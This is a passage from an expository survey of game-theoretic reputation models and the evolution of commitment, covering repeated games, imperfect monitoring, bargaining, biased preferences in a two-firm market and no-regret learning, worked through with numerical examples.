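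In one equilibrium, player 2 alternates and gets 10 and 9 in turn, an average of 9.5. If it always played Left, it would get 10 from the flexible and committed types but at most about 1 from the punishing type, for an expected payoff of at most about 9.1 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1). So player 2 keeps alternating, and player 1 gets 10 and −7 in turn, an average of 1.5.

Player 2 never doubts that Top comes next, because all three types play Top while the pattern holds, yet player 1 still gets 1.5 instead of 10. Player 1 could set itself apart from the punishing type only by playing Bottom, but that would prove that it is not the committed type and leave it with at most 1 a round from then on. Player 2 doesn't know how player 1 would react to a departure from the pattern, and it never finds out because it never departs.

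The problem doesn't depend on the punishing type, which looks contrived and is open to the same objection as the chain store, that the modeler has put the result in by hand. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) describes a game in which player 1 is either flexible or, with probability 0.001, committed to an action that would give each player a payoff of 2 a round. When both have discount factors of at least 0.99, and player 1 is at least as patient as player 2, there is an equilibrium in which a flexible player 1 gets only 1. It plays the commitment action in every round, while player 2 lets a public coin toss decide whether to cooperate. The threat that keeps player 2 from cooperating every time comes from the flexible type itself, which could abandon the commitment action and move both players to a worse equilibrium.

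The loss can also be small. In a simpler example in Schmidt's working paper (1992), player 2 fails to best-respond only once in twenty rounds, and player 1 gets 9.5 instead of 10.

### When the opponent has nothing to lose

Fear of punishment works only on an opponent who could be worse off than it already is. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the other player tries to minimise its payoff. Schmidt defines a game as having conflicting interests if the commitment player 1 would most like to make already holds player 2 to its minimax payoff. Player 2 then risks nothing by playing its best response to that commitment. Schmidt proved that in these games a sufficiently patient player 1 gets at least its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types player 2 thinks player 1 might be.

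The two-firm market meets this condition when the firm can make only 4 or 6 units, because the rival can always secure 9 by making 3. To illustrate the proof, suppose the rival has a discount factor of 0.9. Holding out means giving up 1 for a gain of at most 7 a year, worth 70 in present value. The rival will hold out only if it believes the odds that the firm gives in are, on average, at least 1 to 70. Each time the firm makes 6 units anyway, the firm's reputation grows by a factor of at least 71/70. A reputation that starts at 0.01 can grow by this factor only 324 times without exceeding 1, so the rival holds out in at most 324 years.

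Against one-year rivals, the limit was six years, and a discount factor of 0.935 was enough to guarantee the firm more than the 16 it could earn without a reputation. That guarantee is much harder to get against patient rivals.

| Rival's discount factor | Years of resistance at most | Discount factor the firm needs for a floor above 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 324 | 0.9988 |
| 0.99 | 3,225 | 0.99988 |

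In each row, the firm has to discount the future at about an eightieth of the rival's rate. These are worst-case floors, and the firm may do better. But Schmidt notes that relative patience does matter. In some games with conflicting interests, player 1 falls short of its commitment payoff even when both players become very patient at comparable rates.

The condition of conflicting interests is also necessary. Schmidt proved that in any other game, except trivial ones in which commitment gains nothing, some prior beliefs about player 1's type allow an equilibrium in which player 1 gets less than its commitment payoff. This holds however much more patient player 1 is than player 2, and even when player 1 is almost certainly flexible.

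The results favor reputations for actions that hurt the opponent. A chain known for fighting leaves an entrant with nothing, which is the entrant's minimax payoff, so the theorem protects the chain's reputation. A seller known for high quality leaves the buyer with more than the buyer's minimax payoff, and Pei points out that in a standard example the theorem then guarantees the seller only zero. The theorem also no longer protects the firm's reputation in the two-firm market if the firm can choose any output. The firm could then make 12 units and drive the price to zero, so the rival's minimax payoff would be zero, which is less than the 9 it earns.

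Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996), in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, worked out what a committed player can still count on when the condition fails. Player 2 will not accept less than its minimax payoff over the long run, but it may put up with anything above that. The guarantee is therefore the worst payoff player 1 could get from any response that leaves player 2 at least its minimum:

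floor = lowest *u*₁(*a*, *α*₂) over all responses *α*₂ with *u*₂(*a*, *α*₂) ≥ *v*₂,

where *a* is the commitment action and *v*₂ is player 2's minimax payoff.

In Schmidt's example, *v*₂ is 10/11, or about 0.91. Player 2 could play Right against Top forever, since that gives it 9, which is more than *v*₂. Player 1 would then get −7, so a reputation for Top guarantees it nothing useful. A reputation for Bottom is better, because player 2 must then play Center at least ten times in eleven, but it guarantees player 1 only 0.91, compared with the 10 it could get by a public commitment. In the market with free choice of output, the rival could respond to 6 units by producing 6 of its own, and the firm's guaranteed minimum is zero.

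Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas proved that their bound is tight, so no further argument can raise it. Adding types that follow finitely complicated rules, such as rewarding some responses and punishing others, does not raise it either. A patient opponent who sees everything can therefore take away most of a committed player's advantage, at least in some equilibria.

### Opponents who are equally patient

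Schmidt's theorem lets player 1 become ever more patient while player 2's patience stays fixed. If both are equally patient, even conflicting interests are not enough to guarantee player 1 the commitment payoff. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, recovered that payoff under the stronger condition that the commitment holds player 2 to its minimum and gives player 1 the best payoff of any outcome player 2 would tolerate. The chain-store game satisfies both parts.

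They explain the result by comparing the chain store with a game of pure common interest, in which both players get 1 if they play Up and Left and 0 otherwise. Player 1 may be committed to Up. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas showed in 1997 that player 2 may still play Right for a very long time instead of playing Left at once. If player 2 plays Left and player 1 happens to play Down, player 1 is revealed to be flexible and both get 0 from then on. A patient player 2 would lose so much from this that even a tiny chance of Down deters it, and the chance needed shrinks in proportion to 1 − *δ*. But when Down is that unlikely, playing Up is almost no evidence that player 1 is committed. A reputation therefore takes longer to build the more patient the players are, and the delay cancels the gain from having one.

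The same trick fails in the chain-store game. Suppose one more fight would end entry for good. The chain would then earn nearly 2 a round, the most it can get, so it will share the market now only if it expects to earn nearly as much afterwards. But it earns 2 only when the entrant stays out and gets nothing, so an entrant who wins a concession can expect almost no later reward. The entrant's only reason to enter is therefore the chance that the chain will share in that round, and this chance must be substantial however patient the players are. Each fight then adds noticeably to the chain's reputation, so the number of fights stays bounded.

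The two-firm market fails the stronger condition, even with only two outputs. If the firm made 4 units and the rival made 3, the firm would earn 20, and the rival would tolerate this because it would earn 15. Committing to 6 units earns the firm only 18, which is less than its best tolerable payoff. For games that fail the condition, Cripps and colleagues cite Jimmy Chan's theorem that nearly every payoff above each player's minimum can occur in equilibrium unless the commitment action is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Making 6 units is not always the firm's best choice, so when the two firms are equally patient, a reputation for stubbornness may secure hardly more than the 16 that the firm could have had without it.

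The 2005 result also requires that only one player have a hidden type and that types other than the flexible and the committed one be unlikely. If both players might be committed, Cripps and colleagues expect a war of attrition like the one in Abreu and Gul's bargaining model.

### How imperfect observation can restore the advantage

All these failures depend on player 2 never learning what would happen if it departed from the equilibrium. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues saw that a little noise lets player 2 learn this. In their model, player 1 sees only a signal of player 2's action, and every signal is possible whatever player 2 does. Player 1 will therefore sometimes react to a departure that never happened. Over time, player 2 sees how player 1 responds to every sequence of signals, including those that would follow a real departure, so it can't keep fearing a punishment that player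 1 wouldn't carry out.

Celentani and colleagues proved that if player 2 is patient and player 1 is far more patient, player 1 then gets nearly the highest payoff compatible with player 2 getting its minimum. This can exceed the Stackelberg payoff of a single round, because player 1 can have a reputation for rewarding and punishing. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. If each action comes out wrong with a small probability *ε*, player 1 is guaranteed almost 1.5 − 2*ε*, the payoff it gets when player 2 always cooperates and player 1 alternates between cooperating and defecting. With an error rate of 5%, this is 1.4, whereas the bounds for perfectly observed actions guarantee nothing beyond the minimax payoff.

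The result requires player 2 to give some probability to every commitment type whose behavior depends on a limited stretch of the past. The signals must also reveal player 1's actions, whatever player 2 plays. The less noise there is, the more patient player 1 has to be, so Celentani and colleagues consider the result most relevant when the noise is significant. They suggest thinking of player 1 as a player who deals with many similar opponents and so cares more about its record than any one of them does. Pei finds noisy observation of the opponent plausible for competing firms, which often can't see each other's choices, but implausible for a seller who knows exactly what a buyer bought.

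A commitment more elaborate than simple stubbornness can also secure the advantage against a patient opponent without noise. Pei describes a 1997 result by Robert Evans and Jonathan Thomas in which the committed type punishes each failure to best-respond, for one round the first time, two rounds the second time, and so on. A patient opponent eventually stops provoking the punishments because they become too long. This works only if the opponent already thinks that such a type might exist.

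For equally patient players, the order of moves can matter as much as noise. In *Reputation with Long Run Players*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) studied games in which the players move in turn within each round. Suppose player 2 moves first in the common-interest game and plays Left. Player 1 sees this before choosing. Up gives it 1 immediately and improves its reputation, while Down gives it less and starts the punishment, so a flexible player 1 will not carry out the threat. When both choose at the same time, player 1 may be willing to play Down now and then because it doesn't expect Left and thinks Down won't reduce its payoff. Atakan and Ekmekci proved that a patient player 1 gets nearly its best tolerable payoff in a wide class of games with turn-taking, as long as other commitment types are unlikely or player 2 can learn to rule them out.

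*Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2009) returns to simultaneous moves and shows that noisy observation of player 2 restores the advantage there too. Its theorem covers the two-firm market with two outputs, where it would guarantee a patient firm nearly 20. But there would have to be some chance that the firm is a type that reviews the rival's noisy record over long periods and punishes it for producing too much. The rule this type follows has infinitely many internal states, and it is hard to see why a rival would think any firm might follow it.

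These replies all concern a single opponent. According to *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, facing several long-lived opponents can severely limit what even a very patient player gains from its reputation.

### How imperfect observation wears a reputation away

Noise in what player 1 sees can help it, but noise in what others see of player 1 can make its reputation disappear. In the restaurant example, 80% of meals are good with high effort and 40% with low effort. A patient restaurant can count on a payoff of nearly 2 a round if customers think it might be committed to high effort. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that its reputation still eventually disappears.

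Suppose that customers still couldn't tell whether the restaurant was committed or flexible, however many meals they had observed. That could happen only if both types produced good meals equally often, so a flexible restaurant would have to work as hard as a committed one. Customers who believed this would order the expensive meal whatever the last few meals had been like. But a flexible restaurant would then earn 3 by slacking and 2 by working, with almost no penalty for a bad meal. It would therefore slack and produce fewer good meals than a committed restaurant, which would let customers tell the two apart.

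A numerical example shows how little a single lapse can damage a reputation. Suppose the restaurant's reputation is 0.5 and customers think a flexible restaurant works hard 90% of the time, which would give 76% good meals. The reputation rises to about 0.513 after a good meal and falls to about 0.455 after a bad one. Slacking once makes a bad meal 40 percentage points more likely, so it lowers the reputation by only about 0.02 on average. If customers could see effort directly, the same lapse would reduce the reputation to zero, and fear of this could keep the restaurant working hard forever. With noise, the small losses from many lapses add up until customers know the restaurant is flexible.

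The theorem is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which covers average payoffs counted from the start, when early rounds weigh most. A restaurant with a fixed discount factor can earn nearly 2 on average for a long time and still end up with no reputation. As the reputation shrinks, it has less effect, because the guarantee requires more patience when the reputation is smaller, and eventually more than the restaurant has. Play then approaches an equilibrium of the game without hidden types, which here can mean low effort and cheap meals forever.

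A flexible player who imitates a committed one eventually loses that reputation. Customers learn whether a restaurant is really committed, so one that is ends up with customers who know it. Imitation is the better strategy in the short run, as in the bargaining model, but a real disposition can outlast it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson suggest that lasting reputations need some source of fresh doubt, such as the possibility that a restaurant has changed hands without its customers noticing.

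### Customers who expect slightly too much

The results so far assume that everyone knows what a committed player's record should look like. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, asks what happens when customers are slightly wrong about this. They have probably met few committed restaurants, so they may well imagine that such restaurants hardly ever serve a bad meal.

Suppose the committed restaurant always works hard and 80% of its meals are good, but customers believe the figure would be 81%. They have the right figures for a flexible restaurant. If a flexible restaurant always works hard to build a reputation, 80% of its meals will be good over the long run. Customers expect exactly that from a flexible restaurant that works hard and slightly more from a committed one, so the record is evidence to them that the restaurant is not committed.

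Each meal has a small effect. If customers think that a flexible restaurant works hard, a good meal multiplies the odds of commitment by 0.81/0.80 and a bad meal multiplies them by 0.19/0.20. After 80 good meals and 20 bad ones, the odds have fallen by about 3%. After 10,000 meals in the same proportion, they have fallen to about a twenty-fifth of their original level. If customers had expected a committed restaurant to serve good meals 85% of the time instead of 81%, the odds would have fallen by about 60% in the first hundred meals.

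A flexible restaurant can't preserve its reputation for commitment by slacking. In equilibrium, customers correctly anticipate how often it works hard, and any mixture of high and low effort gives between 40% and 80% good meals, never 81%. In the long run, the record therefore always fits a flexible restaurant better than a committed one. Vong shows that the odds that the restaurant is committed then fall exponentially, fast enough that its average lifetime reputation approaches zero as it becomes more patient.

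Customers who don't seriously suspect that the restaurant is committed treat it as flexible, and it can earn no more than if they had known from the start that it was flexible. For a patient restaurant, that limit is 1.5. With correct beliefs it was guaranteed nearly 2, so a mistake of one percentage point eliminates the gain from reputation.

The same limit applies to any overestimate, however small, but only as the restaurant becomes very patient. With an error of one point, the odds fall by 27% in the first 1,000 meals, so a restaurant that cares mainly about those meals has less to fear. But the reputation argument's guarantee also requires great patience, so the conditions that support it also make small overestimates harmful.

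The advantage survives if the restaurant can produce the record that customers associate with commitment. If they expect 78% good meals from a committed restaurant, a flexible one can match this by working hard 95% of the time, and if it is patient, it can count on a payoff of about 2.05. Customers' mistaken expectation changes what the restaurant needs a reputation for, and here the mistake helps. The advantage also survives when customers expect slightly too little of a committed player, but it is lost when they expect slightly too much.

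Even a less demanding commitment can fail. Suppose that a tenth of customer reports are inconclusive whatever the restaurant does, but customers expect only 9% of reports on a committed restaurant to be inconclusive. No level of effort can bring the rate down to 9%, so the reputation effect collapses even if the committed restaurant works hard only slightly more than half the time.

The effect can also survive if customers are less certain about a committed restaurant's record. The collapse Vong describes requires them to rule out every record the restaurant could produce. If they believe that a committed restaurant probably serves 81% good meals but might serve 80%, a restaurant that always works hard can still convince them, and one that is patient enough again earns close to 2 or more.

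## Selection for stubborn types, and whether opponents can see them

The reputation models assume that players suspect an opponent may really be committed. For example, one chain store in ten might be tough, or one bargainer in a hundred obstinate. The models do not explain where such players come from. If stubborn players earned less than flexible ones and people copied success, stubborn players would soon disappear, and nobody would have reason to suspect an opponent of being one. Evolutionary models are meant to fill this gap, but their conclusions conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether opponents can see which type they face.

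### Bargainers who insist on half

In Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997), two players each demand part of a sum, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than the sum. Ellingsen assumed that flexible players recognize an obstinate opponent and ask for whatever that opponent leaves. When the size of the sum is certain, selection favors obstinate players who insist on at least half, and the only outcome that lasts is an equal split.

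Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, give the exact form of this result, which is that in the populations that last, more than half of the players insist on exactly half and the rest are flexible. To see why, suppose that a share *s* of the players insist on half and that flexible players split evenly with each other, so that everyone gets 0.5. A newcomer who demands nearly everything gets nothing from those who insist on half and nearly everything from the flexible players, or about 1 − *s* on average. The newcomer earns 0.4 and fails if *s* is 60%, but earns 0.6 and spreads if *s* is 40%.

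The obstinate players in this population earn no more than the flexible ones. They last because greedier types can't profit from them, as they easily can from flexible players. Ellingsen (1995) wrote in an earlier version of the paper that "flexibility attracts greediness".

The balance can also break down. As long as everybody gets half, nothing stops the share of flexible players from drifting upwards. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents who bargained for 50,000 periods, copied successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one. In a typical run, nearly everyone insisted on half until shortly before period 20,000, when flexible agents began to spread. Around period 23,000, a few agents who demanded the whole sum appeared by chance, prospered at the expense of the flexible ones, and drove out both other types. Once they had only each other to bargain with, payoffs fell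 almost to zero, and the equal split took nearly 10,000 periods to return. When Dawid and Dermietzel removed the flexible strategy, the equal split appeared quickly and stayed.

Ellingsen found that flexible players spread when the size of the sum is sufficiently uncertain. Suppose, for example, that the sum is either 0.6 or 1.4 with equal probability, and that an obstinate player must fix a demand in advance, while a flexible player sees the sum first. Two players who insist on 0.5 clash whenever the sum is small, so they average 0.25 against each other. A flexible player averages 0.5 against them, because it takes the remaining 0.1 or 0.9. Flexible players therefore spread, and greedy players, who demand 0.6, can then do well because a flexible opponent always concedes that amount. When flexible and greedy players are equally common, both types average 0.45, and one meeting in eight ends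 without a deal because two greedy players face the small sum. Ellingsen's populations with an uncertain sum also contain both flexible and greedy players, with some conflict between them.

### A bias that takes over

In the two-firm market, selection can favor a more aggressive kind of stubbornness than insisting on half. Heifetz and colleagues allowed a bias to take any value within a range and asked where a population would end up. They assumed only that every value is present at the start and that types with higher real payoffs spread faster, whether through inheritance or imitation.

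A firm whose rival overestimates the intercept by *t* earns the most by overestimating it by 3 − *t*/4. The best bias is therefore 3 against an accurate rival, 2.25 against a rival with a bias of 3, and about 2.44 against a rival with a bias of 2.25. These values converge to 2.4, and selection eliminates other biases step by step until every firm overestimates by 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52 at a price of 2.4. An accurate newcomer would earn only 10.24, although each firm would earn 16 if all were accurate.

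Accurate firms disappear because a small bias reduces a firm's profit very little. In a companion paper, *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel show that in almost every game and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player who has it, so the population never converges to players who maximize their real payoffs.

Under the theorem, selection can also produce kindness, rather than stubbornness, if one player's effort raises the return on the other's. For instance, if each unit of a player's effort adds 0.4 to the return on each unit of the partner's, a population whose members can be altruistic or spiteful settles on players who give a partner's payoff a quarter of the weight they give their own.

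Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, found that when opponents can see how tough a bargainer is, selection leads to moderate toughness in a broad class of bargaining procedures. They started from evidence that people overvalue what they already own and judge disputes in their own favor.

A simple sale shows why selection favors moderate rather than extreme stubbornness. A seller owns something that is worthless to him, and the buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The price falls halfway between the buyer's value and the least the seller will accept. A seller who would accept anything earns 0.25 on average. A seller with a minimum of 1/3 loses a third of his sales but gets better prices on the rest, and earns 0.33. With a minimum of 2/3, he loses so many sales that he earns only 0.25. The moderately tough seller gains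 0.08, but the total gain from trade falls from 0.5 to 0.44. Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff found the same trade-off in a 2017 model of international conflict, where irrationally tough actors get better bargains but also end up in more wasteful conflict.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if every possible preference can arise and everyone can see everyone else's, a stable population must be efficient, which casts doubt on outcomes this wasteful. The argument relies on the "secret handshake", which DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton trace to Arthur Robson's 1990 work in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Suppose some newcomers to the market make 4.8 units against the overconfident residents, just as the residents do, but only 3 units against each other. They earn 11.52 against residents, the same as the residents earn,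 and 18 against each other, so they spread. Overconfidence can therefore take over the market only if such newcomers never appear or if using the handshake lowers their earnings.

### When nobody can see the type

The results change when types are hidden. Suppose all firms overestimate by 2.4 and each make 4.8 units, but no firm can see another's beliefs. An accurate newcomer is too rare to affect what its rivals expect, so they keep making 4.8. Its best output against them is 3.6, which earns it 12.96, while the residents earn 11.52. The newcomer's type therefore spreads, and overconfidence disappears.

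Two 2001 papers, one by Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo and the other by Ely and Yilankaya, develop this argument. A hidden type cannot influence its opponent, so only its own actions affect how well it does. If residents are not making the best response, in real payoffs, to the behavior they usually meet, a newcomer can earn more by making that response without opponents reacting to it. A population is safe from such newcomers only if it is at a Nash equilibrium in real payoffs, as Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya confirmed in 2007. In the market, that means 4 units each.

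This restricts what players do but does not rule out a fixed disposition. In this population, a firm that always makes 4 units earns 16, the same as an accurate firm that thinks about its choice, so selection removes only stubborn firms that make a different number of units.

### How often opponents must recognize a bias

Most real opponents are somewhere between these extremes and sometimes recognize a disposition. In a market of accurate firms, one that overestimates by 3 earns 18 when its rival recognizes it and 13.75 when its rival does not. If recognition happens with probability *p*, the overconfident firm does better than an accurate one when

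18*p* + 13.75(1 − *p*) > 16,

which requires *p* to be above about 53%. A firm fixed at 6 units needs 67%, because it loses more when the rival fails to respond.

Firms must recognize their rivals' types more often for overconfidence to remain universal than for it to start spreading. If every firm already overestimates by 3, each earns 10. An accurate newcomer earns 9 if its rival recognizes it. If the rival doesn't, it makes only 5 units and the newcomer earns 12.25. The overconfident firms can therefore keep such newcomers out only if they recognize them more than about 69% of the time. If these are the only two types, they coexist when the recognition rate is between 53% and 69%.

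A firm with a smaller bias can gain even if rivals recognize it much less often. In a market of accurate firms, a firm that overestimates by *t* gains if its rivals recognize it more than 9*t*/(48 + *t*) of the time.

| Overestimate | Profit if recognized | Profit if not | Recognition needed to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.38 | 15.98 | 6% |
| 1 | 17.11 | 15.75 | 18% |
| 2 | 17.78 | 15.00 | 36% |
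| 3 | 18.00 | 13.75 | 53% |
| 4.5 | 17.50 | 10.94 | 77% |

A small enough bias is therefore profitable at any positive rate of recognition. Heifetz and colleagues proved that a population in which firms recognize each other's beliefs in a fraction *p* of encounters settles on a positive bias unless *p* is zero. In the two-firm market, that bias is 24*p*/(9 + *p*). If firms recognize each other half of the time, they end up overestimating by 1.26 and earning 13.96. At 10%, the bias is 0.26 and the profit is 15.63, close to what accurate firms earn. Selection thus supports more stubbornness when types are more visible, and the results for hidden types are a good guide when recognition is rare.

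The same formula applies to a firm that sometimes has no rival. A monopolist that overestimates by *t* loses *t*²/4, the same amount an overconfident firm loses when an accurate rival fails to recognize its overconfidence. A trait that helps against competitors therefore becomes weaker in firms that spend much of their time on problems where no rival is watching.

How much a signal reveals matters as well as how often it appears. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a very rare signal can undermine some Nash equilibria if it fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that an almost uninformative signal, however often it appears, cannot undermine an equilibrium in which every player would lose by changing its action. A plausible reason is that a rare type remains unlikely after weak evidence. If one firm in 100 is overconfident,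 a sign that only overconfident firms show proves that a firm is one of them. A sign that they show twice as often as accurate firms raises the probability only to about 2%, which gives a rival little reason to change its output.

Repeated encounters can make up for players' limited knowledge of each other's types. Heifetz and colleagues point out that such players can still reach the equilibrium for their types by adjusting to what they observe. Suppose each firm best-responds to the other's output in the previous year. In the first year, an unrecognized overconfident firm makes 5.5 units against its rival's 4 and earns 13.75. In the second year, its rival cuts output to 3.25 units, and the firm earns 17.88. It earns 16.89 in the third year, and its profit then settles at 18. Over the first three years, it earns slightly more in total than an accurate firm would have.

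This result depends on both firms responding in a rather simple way. A patient rival might hold out, and the overconfident firm has to keep its belief even though prices are lower than it expects. But the result considerably weakens the case against hidden types when the same players meet for years. That case is strongest when strangers meet without access to each other's records.

### Toughness that survives unseen

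In some games, tough behavior can survive selection even when opponents do not observe it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) finds that it survives in a two-stage version of the demand game, where almost the whole sum may be wasted. In the ultimatum game, however, where a proposer makes one offer and a responder can only accept or reject it, selection eliminates all tough behavior if the proposer does not directly observe that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers.

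The ultimatum result follows the general argument. When proposers cannot see a responder's type, a responder who rejects low offers receives the same offers as everyone else but turns some of them down, and so earns less than one who accepts them.

The demand game is different because a large demand can itself be a best response. In an ordinary one-stage version, suppose one player in nine demands 10% of the sum and the other eight demand 90%. A modest player always gets 10%. A greedy player gets 90% from one opponent in nine and nothing from the rest, which also averages 10%. No other demand earns more, so this mix persists, although it wastes 80% of what the players bargain over. This happens even if players can't see their opponents' types. Because greedy players earn no more than modest ones, their survival isn't evidence of a commitment advantage.

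In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining* (2003), Abreu and Sethi rely on a different mechanism, which directly concerns the reputation models. They assume that rational players' more sophisticated behavior lowers their payoffs. However small this reduction is, a population can be stable only if some of its players follow fixed rules.

In Abreu and Gul's contest, a flexible player's expected payoff is 0.4 when both sides demand 0.6 and are equally patient. If a share *z* of the population is obstinate, an obstinate player's expected payoff is 0.4(1 − *z*^1.5), because two obstinate players who meet never reach a deal. The difference is about 0.013 when 10% of the population is obstinate, but only 0.0004 when 1% is. If being flexible reduces a player's payoff by 0.0004, the two types therefore do equally well when 1% of players are obstinate. Below that share, obstinate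 players earn more and become more common. A smaller reduction would support fewer obstinate players, but some would remain as long as being flexible reduced payoffs at all.

This example includes only one obstinate type, and others could destabilize it. A player who always asks for 0.4 would get it immediately from anyone who demands 0.6 and would avoid the payoff penalty for being flexible. The stable mixture therefore depends on which fixed demands are compatible, and Abreu and Sethi find that stability jointly restricts which obstinate types can coexist and the share of each. According to the working paper, also called *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, outcomes still range from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire sum, and players with fixed rules are most common near those two extremes.

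The reputation models require only a small chance that a player is obstinate. Abreu and Sethi's result implies that a tiny payoff penalty for sophistication could maintain that chance, even if no one can see who is obstinate. But the obstinate players survive only because following a fixed rule avoids the penalty.

### Opponents who refuse to respond

The results for visible types also depend on opponents who yield. In most of these models, players always choose the best action given their preferences and what they know about the other player. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, who studied altruism and spite, added players who take a fixed action no matter whom they face. The two-firm market shows the same effect.

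Suppose that every firm is fixed at 4 units. A rival may recognize an overconfident newcomer, but it doesn't respond, so the newcomer earns 13.75, the same as if it were invisible. If some rivals are flexible and the others are fixed at 4, a visible firm that overestimates by 3 gains only when more than about 53% of rivals are flexible, the same threshold as before.

Allowing fixed actions also makes an overconfident population less secure. A firm fixed at 4.8 units earns 11.52 among firms that overestimate by 2.4, the same as they do, so its type can spread by chance. Once it is common, accurate firms can exploit it by making 3.6 units. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that in their general class of games, neither the altruistic or spiteful population nor a population fixed at the ordinary Nash action can reliably drive out newcomers that do as well as its existing members.

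They then added a penalty for complexity. In a single game, a player who works out a response to each opponent needs more computation than one with a fixed action. However small the penalty, the only stable population consists of players fixed at the ordinary Nash action, which is 4 units in the market. Selection favors inflexible players here too, but they have no commitment advantage. The secret handshake also fails under a small penalty, because recognizing one's own kind is more complicated than always doing the same thing.

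Playing several games can reverse the result, since learning a separate action for each may carry a larger penalty than applying one set of preferences to all of them. In simulations with two games, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that altruistic or spiteful players took over when the penalty for each additional action was large enough and the games differed enough. Where players mostly harmed each other, spiteful players won and the total payoff was close to the lowest possible. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that the necessary penalties may look unrealistically large. They suggest that AI agents trained together by reinforcement learning could acquire such preferences too, because training often penalizes complexity.

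It is unclear whether visible commitment should spread through a population that can learn to ignore it. Ignoring it protects the group, but an individual firm loses a little profit each time it refuses to yield. The firm has to recover that profit by discouraging newcomers or by saving the cost of responding to each opponent.

### Copying the sign without the disposition

A firm would profit most by looking overconfident without being so. Suppose overconfident firms have some visible mark, such as boastful forecasts, and rivals who see it make 3 units. An overconfident firm then earns 18, but an accurate firm that copies the mark can make 4.5 units and earn 20.25.

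Copying will spread, and rivals will notice. If rivals know that a share *s* of the firms with the mark are genuine, they make 4 − *s* units against any firm that shows it. Genuine firms then earn more than the ordinary 16 only if *s* is above 54%. But a copier always earns 2.25 more than a genuine firm, whatever *s* is, so the genuine firms disappear. Since the mark no longer identifies genuine firms, rivals return to 4 units, and everyone earns 16. The general argument, which Heifetz and colleagues attribute to a 2001 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Muhamet Yildiz, is that if showing a disposition costs nothing, opponents ignore it, and behavior returns to that of a population without dispositions.

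A mark can remain informative if faking it puts the faker at a disadvantage. In Frank's example of blushing, people who could control it might react more slowly to danger. Heifetz and colleagues model this by letting each player display any bias, but reducing the player's payoff by *c* times the square of the difference between the displayed and actual bias. Biases and displays then evolve together.

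In the two-firm market, suppose *c* is 0.25, so that an accurate firm would pay 2.25 to pass for one that overestimates by 3. The population ends up with a real bias of 1.26 and a displayed bias of 2.53. Rivals learn to assume that the real bias is half of what they see, so the exaggeration doesn't mislead them, but a firm that stopped exaggerating would look more timid than it is. Each firm earns 13.96 before paying for its display and about 13.56 afterwards. If faking cost more, the real and displayed biases would both approach 2.4, whereas if it cost less, the real bias would shrink towards zero and the displayed bias would grow slightly.

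In a 2019 paper, Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin modeled the ability to deceive as a trait that evolves alongside preferences. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues' summary of the paper, what survives depends on whether the mental effort of deception is great enough relative to its benefits.

A record of past output is harder to fake than a boast. To look like a firm that always makes 6 units, an accurate firm has to make 6 units every year. It therefore gives up the extra 2.25 a year it could earn by imitating that firm without matching its output, and earns no more than the firm it imitates.

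## How much a learning opponent gives away

A rival that best-responds to last year's output yields to a stubborn firm without recognizing that the firm is stubborn, as it did to the overconfident firm. Suppose both firms in the two-firm market make 4 units until one of them fixes its output at 6. In the first year the rival still makes 4, and the committed firm earns 12 instead of 16. The rival then cuts back to 3, and the committed firm earns 18 every year from then on. It loses 4 once and gains 2 in every later year. With a discount factor of *δ*, the later gains are worth 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so fixing output at 6 pays if *δ* is at least 2/3.

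The commitment is worth less to the firm when the rival learns more slowly. If the rival makes 4 units for *K* years before it cuts back to 3, the firm gains from committing only if *δ*^*K* is at least 2/3, where *δ* is the annual discount factor. The rival therefore has to adjust within three years if *δ* is 0.9, and within 40 years if *δ* is 0.99.

A rival with a long memory is slow in this sense. Suppose it best-responds to the average of all the outputs it has seen, starting with ten years of 4 units. The committed firm then earns less than 16 in each of its first 20 years at 6 units, and it doesn't make up the loss until year 60, even if it doesn't discount the future.

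### Learning without regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret. Regret is what the best single action, played every round, would have earned against the same moves by the opponent, minus what the algorithm earned. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as play goes on.

Suppose a firm makes 6 units every year and its rival chooses between 3 and 4. In hindsight 3 is always the rival's better choice, so each year at 4 adds 1 to its regret. If the rival's learning algorithm keeps total regret below the square root of the number of years, the rival can make 4 units in at most 10 of the first 100 years and 100 of the first 10,000. The committed firm's annual profit therefore averages at least 17.4 over the first 100 years and 17.94 over the first 10,000.

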